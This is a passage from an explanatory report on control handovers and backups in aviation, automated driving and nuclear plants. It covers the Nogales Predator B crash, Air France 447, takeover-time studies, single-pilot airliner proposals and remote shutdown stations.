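2. **The control positions match.** He sets his throttle to the same position as hers, so that nothing changes when his controls become active.
3. **The transfer is explicit.** She tells him that he has control and moves the switch that selects his seat.
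4. **One position is active.** Her controls disconnect as his connect, with no gap or overlap. Transfer switches in nuclear plants do a similar job.
5. **Both sides confirm.** He says that he has control and checks that the aircraft responds. She stays ready to take it back until he has done so.

In an emergency there may be no time for the first two steps, which is one reason sudden handovers are more dangerous than planned ones.

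### The Predator B crash near Nogales

On April 25, 2006, an uncrewed Predator B surveillance aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after a handover between two consoles shut off its fuel. Nobody on the ground was hurt, although it came down within 100 yards of a house. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the aircraft, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it under contract.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly from the agent's. Both consoles had a condition lever, whose function depended on what the console was controlling. The table is based on *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash.

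| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The lever on the camera console was usually in the middle.

The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reports that a screen on the first console then went blank and came back with frozen data. The pilot told the agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the ground station. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back, and CBP's procedures called for a technician to act as co-pilot, but neither happened.

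The pilot did not consult the five-item checklist. By his own account he did the first two items, checking that the stabilisation system was on and the ignition was "hot". He was in a hurry and did not do the other three, which were to match the levers, so the second console took control with its lever in the middle and closed the fuel valve.

Four seconds after the transfer, an engine-out warning appeared on a lower display. The ground station lost all data from the aircraft about two minutes later. The second console had not frozen, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem. But the console's main display did not show engine data, which a camera operator does not need, and every fault set off the same warning tone. The technician heard the tone and thought the satellite link had failed.

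The pilot saw the aircraft losing height and thought the second console had frozen too. On the technician's advice, the crew cut the data link to trigger the aircraft's automatic lost-link procedure, which should have made it climb. But the engine had stopped, so the aircraft kept descending until hills or the horizon blocked the direct radio path from the ground. The aircraft had switched off its backup satellite link to save battery power after the engine stopped. The automatic ignition needed the satellite system, so it could not work either. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues criticise this single point of failure, which gave operators a false sense of security.

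CBP had approved the pilot to fly only if an instructor was in the ground station. The instructor was in a hangar across the ramp when the pilot phoned him. By the time the instructor arrived and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions, the crew had already cut the link. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which did not require him to match this lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed five training events, including handovers on the ground and in the air.

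The NTSB gave the skipped checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause. It also cited poor maintenance and oversight, and repeated, unresolved console lockups. A log recorded 16 lockups in less than five months, two of them just before this flight. Technicians had responded to the last one by swapping the main processor cards between the consoles, which could have moved the fault to the backup. In 2004, switching control between positions had also shut off the fuel to a similar Coast Guard aircraft, but its crew restarted the engine.

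The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. The Board asked CBP to have the system modified to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and to give clearer warnings, ranked by urgency. It also asked CBP to fix the cause of the lockups, train pilots better for emergencies, and keep a backup pilot or an equally effective substitute available.

### Why a working backup still lost the aircraft

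The second console worked as designed. It took control, read the position of the lever and sent the corresponding command. A calculation based only on whether the backup was available would have counted this as a success.

A designer therefore has to include the chance that the handover itself goes wrong. If the main console is unavailable with probability p, the backup with probability q, and a handover fails with probability h, then the probability of losing control is

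P(loss) = p × [1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)]

This assumes the three failures are independent. If p and q are both 0.01 and one handover in 20 fails, for example, the risk is 0.01 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 0.0006, which is six times the risk with perfect handovers. A backup console that never failed would reduce this only to 0.0005, while halving the number of failed handovers would reduce it to about 0.00035.

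### The interval in which nobody is in control

If the automation or the data link fails, nobody may be in control until the person aboard takes over. Driscoll and colleagues argue that how long that takes depends on how far the person is "out of the loop". A pilot may have to reach the controls, work out what is happening and then decide what to do.

Even a short distance from the controls can delay a pilot in taking over. On Aeroflot Flight 593, the captain let his two children sit in the pilots' seats, and his son accidentally disengaged part of the autopilot. The crew could not get back to the controls in time, partly because g-forces made it hard to move. All 75 people aboard died.

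A pilot at the controls may still need time to become fully alert. Driscoll and colleagues describe an Air Canada pilot who had just woken up, mistook Venus for an approaching aircraft and dived to avoid it, injuring sixteen people.

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 needed 50 minutes to sort through the warnings after an engine broke apart. They could still control the aircraft during that time because there were five pilots in the cockpit, so some could fly while others diagnosed the damage. A lone pilot would have had to do both.

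### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard the Airbus A330 died. According to the BEA's final report, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

The co-pilot who was flying immediately said, "I have the controls." The transfer was explicit, but he did not know the aircraft's condition. No message identified the airspeed readings as the problem, and the flight computers had switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

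One co-pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees in about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but the first co-pilot's corrections were too small. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it.

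About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the second co-pilot took control by giving his own stick priority. The first took priority back almost at once, without announcing it. Later, both moved their sticks at the same time. The captain returned with less than three minutes of the flight left, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

Command had also changed hands informally. Before his rest, the captain had implicitly made the less experienced co-pilot his relief. In the emergency, the more experienced co-pilot began to lead, but nobody formally gave him command.

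The crew did not use the emergency manoeuvre for lost airspeed readings, and the BEA found that other crews who had this problem in cruise had not used it either. Both co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the many warning messages that appeared on the real flight.

### Measured takeover times

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on handovers from automated cars to their drivers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way.

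The table gives some of the averages they collected.

| Conditions | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Urgent, light traffic, young drivers with no other task | 2.58 seconds |
| Urgent, heavy traffic, young drivers with no other task | 3.52 seconds |
| Urgent, light traffic, drivers watching a video, with a visual and vibrating alert | 1.88 seconds |
| Not urgent, light traffic, young drivers reading | 3.61 seconds |
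| Not urgent, light traffic, older drivers reading | 4.33 seconds |

An earlier analysis of 520 cases found average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Data from four vehicle manufacturers gave a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers, so simulator results may not transfer directly to real cars.

Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one experiment without urgent hazards, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 714 metres in 25.7 seconds.

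A person can take control quickly without understanding the situation. The Air France co-pilot took over almost immediately, so he would have scored very well on takeover time. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation made faster immediate responses, such as looking back at the road, but that drivers' first conscious control input depended more on their spare mental capacity.

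Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied real takeovers from systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. They examined 6,206 cases in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of those 2,031 cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide if their speeds stayed the same) was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

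This means that a car's collision protection should keep working for at least a few seconds after the driver takes over. It does not show that the handovers made driving more dangerous, because the gap was already closing and might have closed further if the automation had stayed on.

### When the data link fails

A vehicle can detect a lost link by checking whether any message from the remote station has arrived within a set time. Suppose the station sends one message a second and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting lost. Three messages in a row would go missing about three times an hour, but six in a row only about once in 300 hours. Waiting longer therefore makes false alarms rarer, but when the link really is lost, the vehicle goes longer without remote control before it responds.

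Real signal losses often come in groups. For example, Driscoll and colleagues note that part of the aircraft may block the signal during a manoeuvre. A designer would therefore need to measure how long interruptions last before choosing how long the system should wait before responding.

The NTSB described the Predator B's normal response to a lost link. If the aircraft was well below a preset altitude, it first turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds. It then flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles from where the procedure had begun. After reaching that point at the right altitude, or after 30 minutes, it followed a planned route while the crew tried to restore the link. It could not land by itself, so if they failed, it would eventually run out of fuel and crash.

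The lost-link procedure depended on settings that the crew had to keep up to date. On the accident flight, the aircraft was authorised to patrol between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, but the initial lost-link altitude was still 9,000 feet because the pilot had not raised it after leaving the take-off area. A lost link could have sent the aircraft below its reserved airspace even with a working engine. The NTSB also found that the planners had not given enough thought to keeping the route away from populated areas, and recommended adding a safe place for a crash landing.

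A crash landing in an empty place may be acceptable for an uncrewed aircraft, but not for one with people aboard. If the pilot of the illustrative aircraft is fit to fly, the software's best default is probably to stay on the current route and alert her, so she can decide whether to continue, return or take the controls. An unexpected turn for home could confuse her or put the aircraft in the path of other traffic.

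If the pilot doesn't respond within a set time, the software should fly the aircraft back and land it. This would help if the pilot had fainted and the link had failed, because neither she nor the remote operator could then order the return. Driscoll and colleagues cite a suggestion that single-pilot airliners would need automation that cannot hand back control while the pilot is out of the cockpit.

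### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Giving people more time to take over has the best experimental support. Liang and colleagues found that drivers generally perform better when they have more time than they need, but very early requests can seem like false alarms. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a margin, though this needs further testing. Extra warning is impossible when the failure is sudden, as on Air France 447.

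Matching the controls would have prevented the engine shutdown at Nogales, but the crash shows the danger of relying on a hurried pilot to do it. One proposal after the accident was to block transfers between consoles whose levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not assess whether this worked because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details. Carrigan and colleagues recommend a similar lockout with a warning. A lockout could prevent a necessary transfer, particularly if the first console had frozen and could not transmit its lever positions. The equipment could instead compare the second console's lever positions with the last commands the aircraft had received.

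Automatic synchronisation would avoid some of this difficulty. The second console would keep the aircraft's current settings when it took over, and each lever would have no effect until the pilot moved it to match the current setting. This is a sensible design, but none of the studies described here measured how many errors it prevents. The PW Orca had a related safeguard against a misplaced disarm switch, but a software update made that safeguard ineffective. Engineers would need to retest such a safeguard after every update.

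Ordinary driving offers some support for letting people take over by touching the controls. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 percent of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. Drivers evidently use this method without waiting for a request, but Wang and Zhou did not compare its safety with that of a separate switch. Taking over by touch also makes accidental takeovers easier, as on the Aeroflot flight. When two people have controls, they still need to say who is flying.

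The evidence for rehearsed drills is mixed. The Nogales pilot had not completed his handover training, and the Predator B had no simulator for him to practise in. The Air France co-pilots had practised for the failure they met, yet neither called for the procedure. The BEA noted that pilots in simulators usually have some idea of which failure is coming, so the drills do not reproduce the surprise of a real one. Instructors could vary the fault and introduce it without warning during an unrelated exercise, although a simulator cannot reproduce every combination of signals a crew might face.

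## Why do airliners keep two pilots aboard, and could one be on the ground?

Airliners keep two pilots aboard because each can do the other's whole job and sits close enough to notice when the other is ill or mistaken. A pilot on the ground could do some of this, but nobody has yet shown that it would be as safe as having both pilots aboard. In 2025 the European regulator EASA concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify even leaving one pilot alone at the controls in cruise while the other slept nearby.

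European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats and in every turbojet, according to the *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), a study that EASA commissioned. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, usually through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring typically handles the radio and watches the instruments and the other pilot. If the pilot flying collapses, the pilot monitoring has the same training and information, and a full set of controls. Each pilot can therefore control the aircraft alone, unlike the observer in the illustrative aircraft, who can only disconnect the software.

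An airliner also has several flight computers, electrical supplies and actuators (the devices that move the control surfaces). This equipment keeps the aircraft responding to commands after a component fails, but it mostly can't detect a mistaken command. If a pilot selects the wrong altitude, the computers fly the aircraft there, and only the second pilot is likely to question the choice.

### When both pilots move the controls

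Because either pilot can take over, both sometimes try to fly at once. On Boeing airliners and many others, a linkage makes the two control columns move together, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. But a serious disagreement becomes a physical struggle over the controls, as in the Japan Airlines crash of 1982.

Most Airbus airliners now in service have a small sidestick beside each pilot, and the two sticks are not linked. The flight computers add the two inputs and limit the total to what one stick could command at full travel. If both pilots pull back 60 percent of the way, the aircraft responds as if one had pulled all the way. If one pulls back and the other pushes forward by the same amount, the inputs cancel out. Lights and a "dual input" voice warning alert the crew when both pilots are using their sticks.

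A pilot can end the conflict by holding down a button on the sidestick, which gives that stick priority and disconnects the other. The other pilot can take priority back by pressing the same button on their own stick, so the last to press has control. The designers gave neither seat permanent authority because either pilot might need to take over from the other.

The Air France 447 investigation found that the co-pilots took priority from each other and later moved their sticks at the same time. The sticks were not linked, so neither man could feel the other's input. The priority button could settle which stick the computers responded to, but the pilots still had to agree aloud on who was flying, and they didn't.

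### How often pilots become incapacitated

The UK rate of about 0.25 percent of pilots a year comes from data about 20 years old. A newer Australian rate is per flight rather than per pilot. Martins, Lieb and colleagues report in *Toward single pilot operations* that one of the pilots became incapacitated on 29 of every million departures from 2010 to 2014, or about one flight in 34,000. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about 11 cases a year.

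If each flight had two pilots, each of them became incapacitated on about 14.5 flights per million. If the two cases were independent, the probability of losing both pilots on the same flight would be

(14.5 / 1,000,000)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one flight in five billion. Pilots can share a cause, however, such as fumes in the cockpit. If one in every thousand incapacitations affected both pilots, the figure would be one flight in 34 million. That is about 140 times worse, but still far better than one in 69,000, the rate at which a single pilot would leave nobody fit to fly.

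Many of these cases were probably much milder than a collapse, because Martins and colleagues define incapacitation as any physical or mental state that harms a pilot's performance. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, but don't state whether that is per flight or per hour. They also say that periodic medical examinations can't predict more than half of all incapacitations, so better screening would not remove the need for a backup.

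A second pilot can also be slow to notice that the other is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect it, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues treat that average as the standard any replacement for the second pilot would have to meet.

### Workload and mistakes

A second pilot is also useful when both are well. If the crew smell smoke, someone may have to switch off part of the electrical or air-conditioning system, see whether the smoke changes, and then try another part, perhaps while wearing an oxygen mask and goggles. One pilot can do this while the other flies and talks to air traffic control, but a pilot alone has to do all three.

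The evidence that second pilots catch mistakes is less clear. Berendsen, a Boeing 747 pilot for Lufthansa, argues in *Single-pilot operations* that two-pilot crews have saved far more flights than ill-intentioned pilots have destroyed, but he gives no count. Crews have little reason to report an error that one of them corrected within seconds. The experiments on automation bias described earlier found no clear advantage for pairs, although they tested only some kinds of mistake.

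Accident records from small business jets offer a rough comparison. In September 2026, the FAA announced that it would stop granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two. When flown by one pilot, these aircraft had about twice the accident rate of Citations approved for a single pilot over 18 years, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026).

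Two industry associations have questioned the data. AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports that the FAA based its comparison on the number of aircraft instead of hours flown. If each two-pilot aircraft flew twice as many hours, the difference would disappear.

A larger difficulty is that both groups had only one pilot aboard, so the figure doesn't measure how much safer a second pilot makes the same aircraft. It suggests that flying alone is riskier in a cockpit designed for two pilots than in one designed for a single pilot. Poor training may explain part of the difference, since the FAA also found incomplete and falsified records among those who trained and tested pilots under the exemptions.

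### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA to let one of the two pilots on long flights leave the cockpit to rest during the cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns, and the change could reduce how many pilots an airline needs.

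The manufacturers have a reasonable case. Cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight, and the autopilot does most of the flying. A pilot who has slept properly may land more safely than one who has been awake all night. Crews already do something similar under European rules, which allow one pilot to take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully, while the other flies alone.

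The proposed rest is much longer. Rutten and colleagues studied a 150-minute period, including time to wake up and hear a briefing, during which the resting pilot leaves the cockpit. Their project tested the idea with crews in two simulators, one for the Airbus A320 and one for the A350. The A320 experiment concentrated on fatigue, boredom and waking, and the A350 experiment on how a pilot alone would handle failures.

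| Simulator | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A320 | Staying alert alone | 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue; several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep |
| A320 | Engine fire after the resting pilot's return | No difference in performance from crews who had not had their rest cut short |
| A320 | Working together again after an interrupted rest | Crews found it difficult |
| A350 | Medical emergency in the cabin | Pilots who recalled their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited |
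| A350 | Complex system failure | Workload could become high but varied widely between crews |
| A350 | Staying out of decisions for a fixed time after waking | Most participants found this hard |

The engine-fire result is the most encouraging, but the test was fairly gentle. The resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire broke out, although he or she had been awake for less than three minutes. A fire that began while that pilot was asleep would have been a harder test. The test also had few participants.

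In the medical emergency, one pilot flying alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. One error isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but a colleague in the next seat might have caught this kind of mistake at once.

The fatigue results weaken the argument that cruise is easy enough for one person. Pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower, but they were bored throughout, and a quiet cockpit makes it harder to stay awake.

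#### A backup who is asleep

The resting pilot might need many minutes after waking to become useful as a backup. People are often slow and confused just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on crews' performance, but earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. People also judge their own recovery poorly. A captain who woke to an emergency would probably want to take charge immediately, whatever the procedure required.

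Some emergencies would leave no time for recovery. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues assume that the aircraft would start an emergency descent by itself, but they are unsure whether a sleeping pilot could react fast enough.

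Something must also detect when the pilot flying is incapacitated. Cameras can measure how often someone blinks, but sunglasses or poor light may make them unreliable. Software could look for illogical commands, but in cruise a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could measure every kind of incapacitation. They expect pilots to reject sensors attached to the body, which would be more intrusive.

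Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment between checks, the average delay before discovery would be seven and a half minutes, five times the 90 seconds that a colleague needed in the 1971 simulation. A flight attendant might also miss subtle confusion, and many cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

The pilot flying might also need the toilet while the other pilot rests. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, but the rest period in the study lasts two and a half hours. The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in because of possible turbulence, so if the need became urgent, they would have to wake a colleague who was not ready to take over or leave the controls unattended.

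#### What the study could not settle

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate "an equivalent level of safety" with one pilot in cruise. They did not estimate how many more accidents there would be. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would support or monitor the pilot, so they could not judge how well these would work. A better cockpit might therefore change the conclusion, but the manufacturers still have to supply the evidence.

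The study also casts doubt on the financial case. It found that most of an airline's costs would stay the same, while new equipment and training would add to them. Airlines might save money if regulators allowed longer duty periods, but the researchers found no sign of such a change. They also couldn't tell whether pilots would be better rested. This weakens the manufacturers' best safety argument, because pilots who get more opportunities to sleep may also work longer hours.

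### A second pilot on the ground

A larger step would be to fly the whole route with one pilot aboard and another at a remote station. Airlines would spend less on crew and need fewer pilots if there were a shortage. As part of the European research project SAFELAND, Martins and colleagues developed a plan for the hardest case, when the only pilot aboard becomes incapacitated. In cruise, the response would go roughly as follows.

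1. A health monitor detects the problem, and the aircraft disables the cockpit controls so that the pilot can't move them by accident.
2. The autopilot follows the last instruction from air traffic control, and the system alerts a ground operator who is watching several flights.
3. The operator calls the pilot to rule out a false alarm, takes command and declares an emergency.
4. A stand-by operator, who has no other aircraft to watch, learns the situation and takes over.
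5. The stand-by operator chooses an airport from a list that the software provides, and agrees a route with air traffic control.
6. The aircraft flies the route and lands automatically.

Under the plan, the ground operator does not use the throttle or stick, which avoids much of the difficulty with delayed steering. The ground station can also be simpler. Berendsen, citing NASA research from 2016, argues that a station for manual flying would need many features of the real cockpit. An airline with several types of aircraft would probably then need several types of station.

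Thirty-two experts, including pilots and air traffic controllers, helped develop the first version at a workshop in 2020. The project's advisers later gave the least support to a version in which air traffic controllers would help control the aircraft. These were expert opinions on a design, so they can't show how often a rescue would succeed.

The plan also depends on unproven equipment. It assumes a data link that never drops out and a monitor that reliably detects incapacitation, and Rutten and colleagues could not find such a monitor. The plan covers only complete incapacitation, not a pilot who is awake but confused and insists on flying. The weather at the chosen airport would also have to be within the limits for automatic landing.

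Even a good monitor could produce mostly false alarms, because real cases are so rare. A monitor that never missed an incapacitation but raised a false alarm on one flight in 10,000 would report about 14 or 15 real cases and 100 false ones over a million flights with one pilot aboard. Berendsen imagines a pilot who wakes from a permitted nap to find that the ground has diverted his flight from Qatar to Libya and won't give back control. SAFELAND would let a healthy pilot take control back, but the equipment would then have to distinguish that pilot from a confused one pressing the same switch.

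#### Equipment that must always be trustworthy

The equipment that lets a ground pilot take over in an emergency must be on, and therefore safe, during every flight, because an unconscious pilot aboard can't switch it on.

A simple calculation shows how this affects the design. Let a be the probability that the pilot becomes incapacitated on a flight, u the probability that the ground system is unavailable when needed, and c the probability that it sends a dangerous wrong command on any flight. If nobody could recover from either kind of failure, then

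P(loss) ≈ a × u + c

With a at 14.5 per million and u at 0.01, the first term is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one flight in seven million. For wrong commands to cause no more losses than that, c must be equally small, so the system could fail to respond one time in a hundred but send a dangerous command only once in about seven million flights.

Driscoll and colleagues contrast a remote override with automatic landing. A crew switches on automatic landing when it wants to use it, so engineers can concentrate on faults during those few minutes, but they can't make the same argument for a remote override.

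If the override uses three data links to provide the required availability and integrity, the aircraft needs six external antennas, because each link needs a spare in case the aircraft's body blocks the signal. Driscoll and colleagues question whether removing one pilot would save enough to pay for such a system.

### The positions in 2026

Pilots' unions want to use the new technology while keeping two pilots aboard. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argued in a paper for the assembly of the UN's civil aviation organisation that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but can't compensate for a missing pilot. Berendsen adds that the two pilots in a cockpit are interchangeable, whereas a pilot on the ground can't help if the link fails. The unions have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but EASA's study supports them on incapacitation, fatigue and cross-checking.

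A second pilot can also be the danger, as on Germanwings. Gulf News' *flydubai incident* (2026) reports that UAE prosecutors allege a flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain with an emergency axe on September 30, 2026. The aircraft landed safely because two other pilots were aboard, travelling to operate the return flight. The investigation is still open.

After EASA published the study's results in June 2025, Airbus said that pilots would "remain at the heart of operations", according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, called the study a "reality check" but warned that the motives for reducing crews remained. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expected advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to stay in research for some years.

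EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that January. The 2030 date was for the decision, not for starting reduced-crew flights. By the time of the study, according to AFM, EASA had no timetable for changing the rules and did not foresee single-pilot airliners within the next decade. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) concerns smaller crews, though one would improve the systems that alert crews to problems on existing large aircraft.

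In September 2026, EASA was developing requirements for particular uses of AI in aviation, and developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). But EASA wants proof that new cockpit technology is beneficial on normal two-pilot flights before it considers removing a pilot. A possible "smart cockpit" would reduce the pilots' workload, monitor their alertness and protect against security threats.

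This order makes a health monitor easier to test, because the second pilot can confirm or reject each alarm and take over if the monitor misses something. The testing will be slow, though. At the Australian rate, a monitor would have to fly on about 3.4 million departures to encounter 100 real incapacitations, which would take an airline with 1,000 flights a day more than nine years. Several airlines could pool their results, and simulators could supply some of the evidence sooner.

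## How do nuclear plants keep control when the main control room is lost?

If fire, smoke or gas drives operators out of a nuclear plant's main control room, they can shut down the reactor and keep it cool from another station in the plant. Automatic protection works even if nobody is at either location, and staff can operate some equipment directly at the equipment itself. The arrangement fails if one fire can disable several of these safeguards, and several US plants have had electrical faults that could have allowed this.

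A reactor's shutdown station is usually in another room of the same plant and uses cables, while an aircraft's remote station may be hundreds of miles away and depend on a radio link. A reactor also doesn't have to be steered while its operators change rooms.

### Why stopping the reactor is not enough

Operators stop the chain reaction with a reactor trip, which quickly inserts neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. The fuel then keeps producing decay heat, because the radioactive material already in it continues to break down. A common approximation for the heat output P, at t seconds after a trip that followed T seconds of running at power P₀, is

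P / P₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

The table applies this to an illustrative reactor that has produced 3,000 megawatts of heat for a year.

| Time since the trip | Share of full power | Heat output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6% | 180 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 1% | 30 megawatts |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 13 megawatts |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 megawatts |

Thirty megawatts of heat would boil away about 48 tonnes of water an hour. Unlike a parked car, which needs nothing more from its driver, a reactor stays in a safe state only while something carries this heat away. A shutdown station therefore needs valves, pumps and instruments as well as a stop button. But the operators usually have minutes or hours to act, while a pilot may have seconds.

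### The layers in one design

The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes automatic systems that can shut down and cool the AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor designed by Westinghouse, without an operator. If the plant loses outside power, coolant circulates by natural convection through a heat exchanger in a large water tank. The water in the tank starts to boil after one or two hours, the steam condenses on the inside of the containment shell, and a gutter returns the water to the tank. The coolant falls to 420°F within 36 hours.

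The valves that release the reactor's pressure run on batteries that last at least 24 hours, and a timer opens the valves automatically before the batteries run down. At about 22 hours, before the timer finishes, operators may have to judge whether the plant needs its pressure released. If it doesn't, they switch off everything running on the batteries so that they can still open the valves later.

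| Layer | What it can do | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic protection | Trip the reactor and start cooling | A software fault in all the redundant computers |
| Main control room | Run the plant, trip the reactor, start safety systems by hand | Fire, smoke or gas in the room |
| Remote shutdown workstation | Bring the reactor to a safe shutdown and hold it there | Damage to shared wiring or power supplies |
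| Controls at the equipment | Trip the reactor at its switchgear, trip the turbine, start or stop a diesel generator | Blocked access, or poor communication between staff |

The trip switchgear is a set of breakers that supply power to the control rod mechanisms. Opening them releases the rods, so someone at the switchgear can stop the reactor even if both control stations are unusable. But that person can't monitor the whole plant or manage its cooling from there.

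According to *Remote Control at Nuclear Power Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016), the shutdown station at many plants is a panel with only the minimum controls and instruments needed to cool the core. The AP1000's workstation has the same capabilities as an operator's desk in the main control room, but operators may use it only after evacuating that room. They trip the reactor before they leave, so they use the workstation to keep the reactor safe, not to generate power.

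Westinghouse did not have to build the workstation's controls to the standard for safety equipment, because the automatic systems don't need an operator. Westinghouse also assumed that no other accident would happen during the evacuation, although the design allows for a loss of outside power and one equipment failure.

### Criterion 19 and the Browns Ferry fire

The main US rule, General Design Criterion 19, dates from 1971 and requires every plant to have a control room from which operators can run the reactor safely and manage an accident. The plant must also have equipment outside that room that can promptly bring the reactor to hot shutdown and keep it safe there, and that could later bring it to cold shutdown. The chain reaction has stopped in hot shutdown, but the coolant is still hot and under pressure until it cools below its normal boiling point, which is cold shutdown.

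A second set of controls is little use if its cables run through the same room as the first set's. On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks in the cable spreading room, where cables converged beneath the control room for two reactors. The candle started a fire that burned for nearly six and a half hours, and smoke entered the control room.

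The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, and Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems. Its operators lowered the reactor's pressure and used a condensate pump, part of the ordinary water supply, to keep the core covered. The emergency pumps were separate machines, but their cables ran through the same room, so the fire disabled them together. The beta-factor model represents this kind of common-cause failure.

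Criterion 19 required shutdown equipment outside the control room four years before this fire. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, nevertheless traces remote shutdown panels back to the fire. The fire's main lesson was to keep redundant cables apart. The NRC's 1980 fire rules require plants whose redundant cables share a room to have a means of shutdown that does not depend on that room.

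The American Nuclear Society's *Criteria for Remote Shutdown for Light Water Reactors* (1983), since replaced by a later edition, required the controls on shutdown panels to be physically remote from both the control room and the cable spreading areas, and to operate at least one complete channel of shutdown equipment.

### Transferring control

The ANS standard also forbids controlling the plant from both places at once. A plant can enforce this with written procedures or with transfer switches, which disconnect one set of controls and connect the other. A switch is safer in a fire because burning wires in an empty control room can short-circuit and send commands that no person gave.

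An evacuation of the AP1000's control room would go as follows.

1. The operators trip the reactor and leave.
2. In a separate fire zone, they open an access panel, which sets off alarms in the control room and at the workstation.
3. They turn several transfer switches, each of which covers one group of equipment.
4. Each switch disconnects that group from the control room and connects it to the workstation, with further alarms.
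5. The operators take over from displays that were already running before the transfer.

Live displays show operators the plant's condition before they take control. The Nogales pilot's second console, by contrast, had no engine data on its main display. Because the switches are separate, a faulty one affects only one group of equipment.

The switches leave the control room's manual trip buttons connected because operators can safely have stop controls in several places. Operators can adjust a valve from only one place at a time, just as people usually steer a vehicle from only one position.

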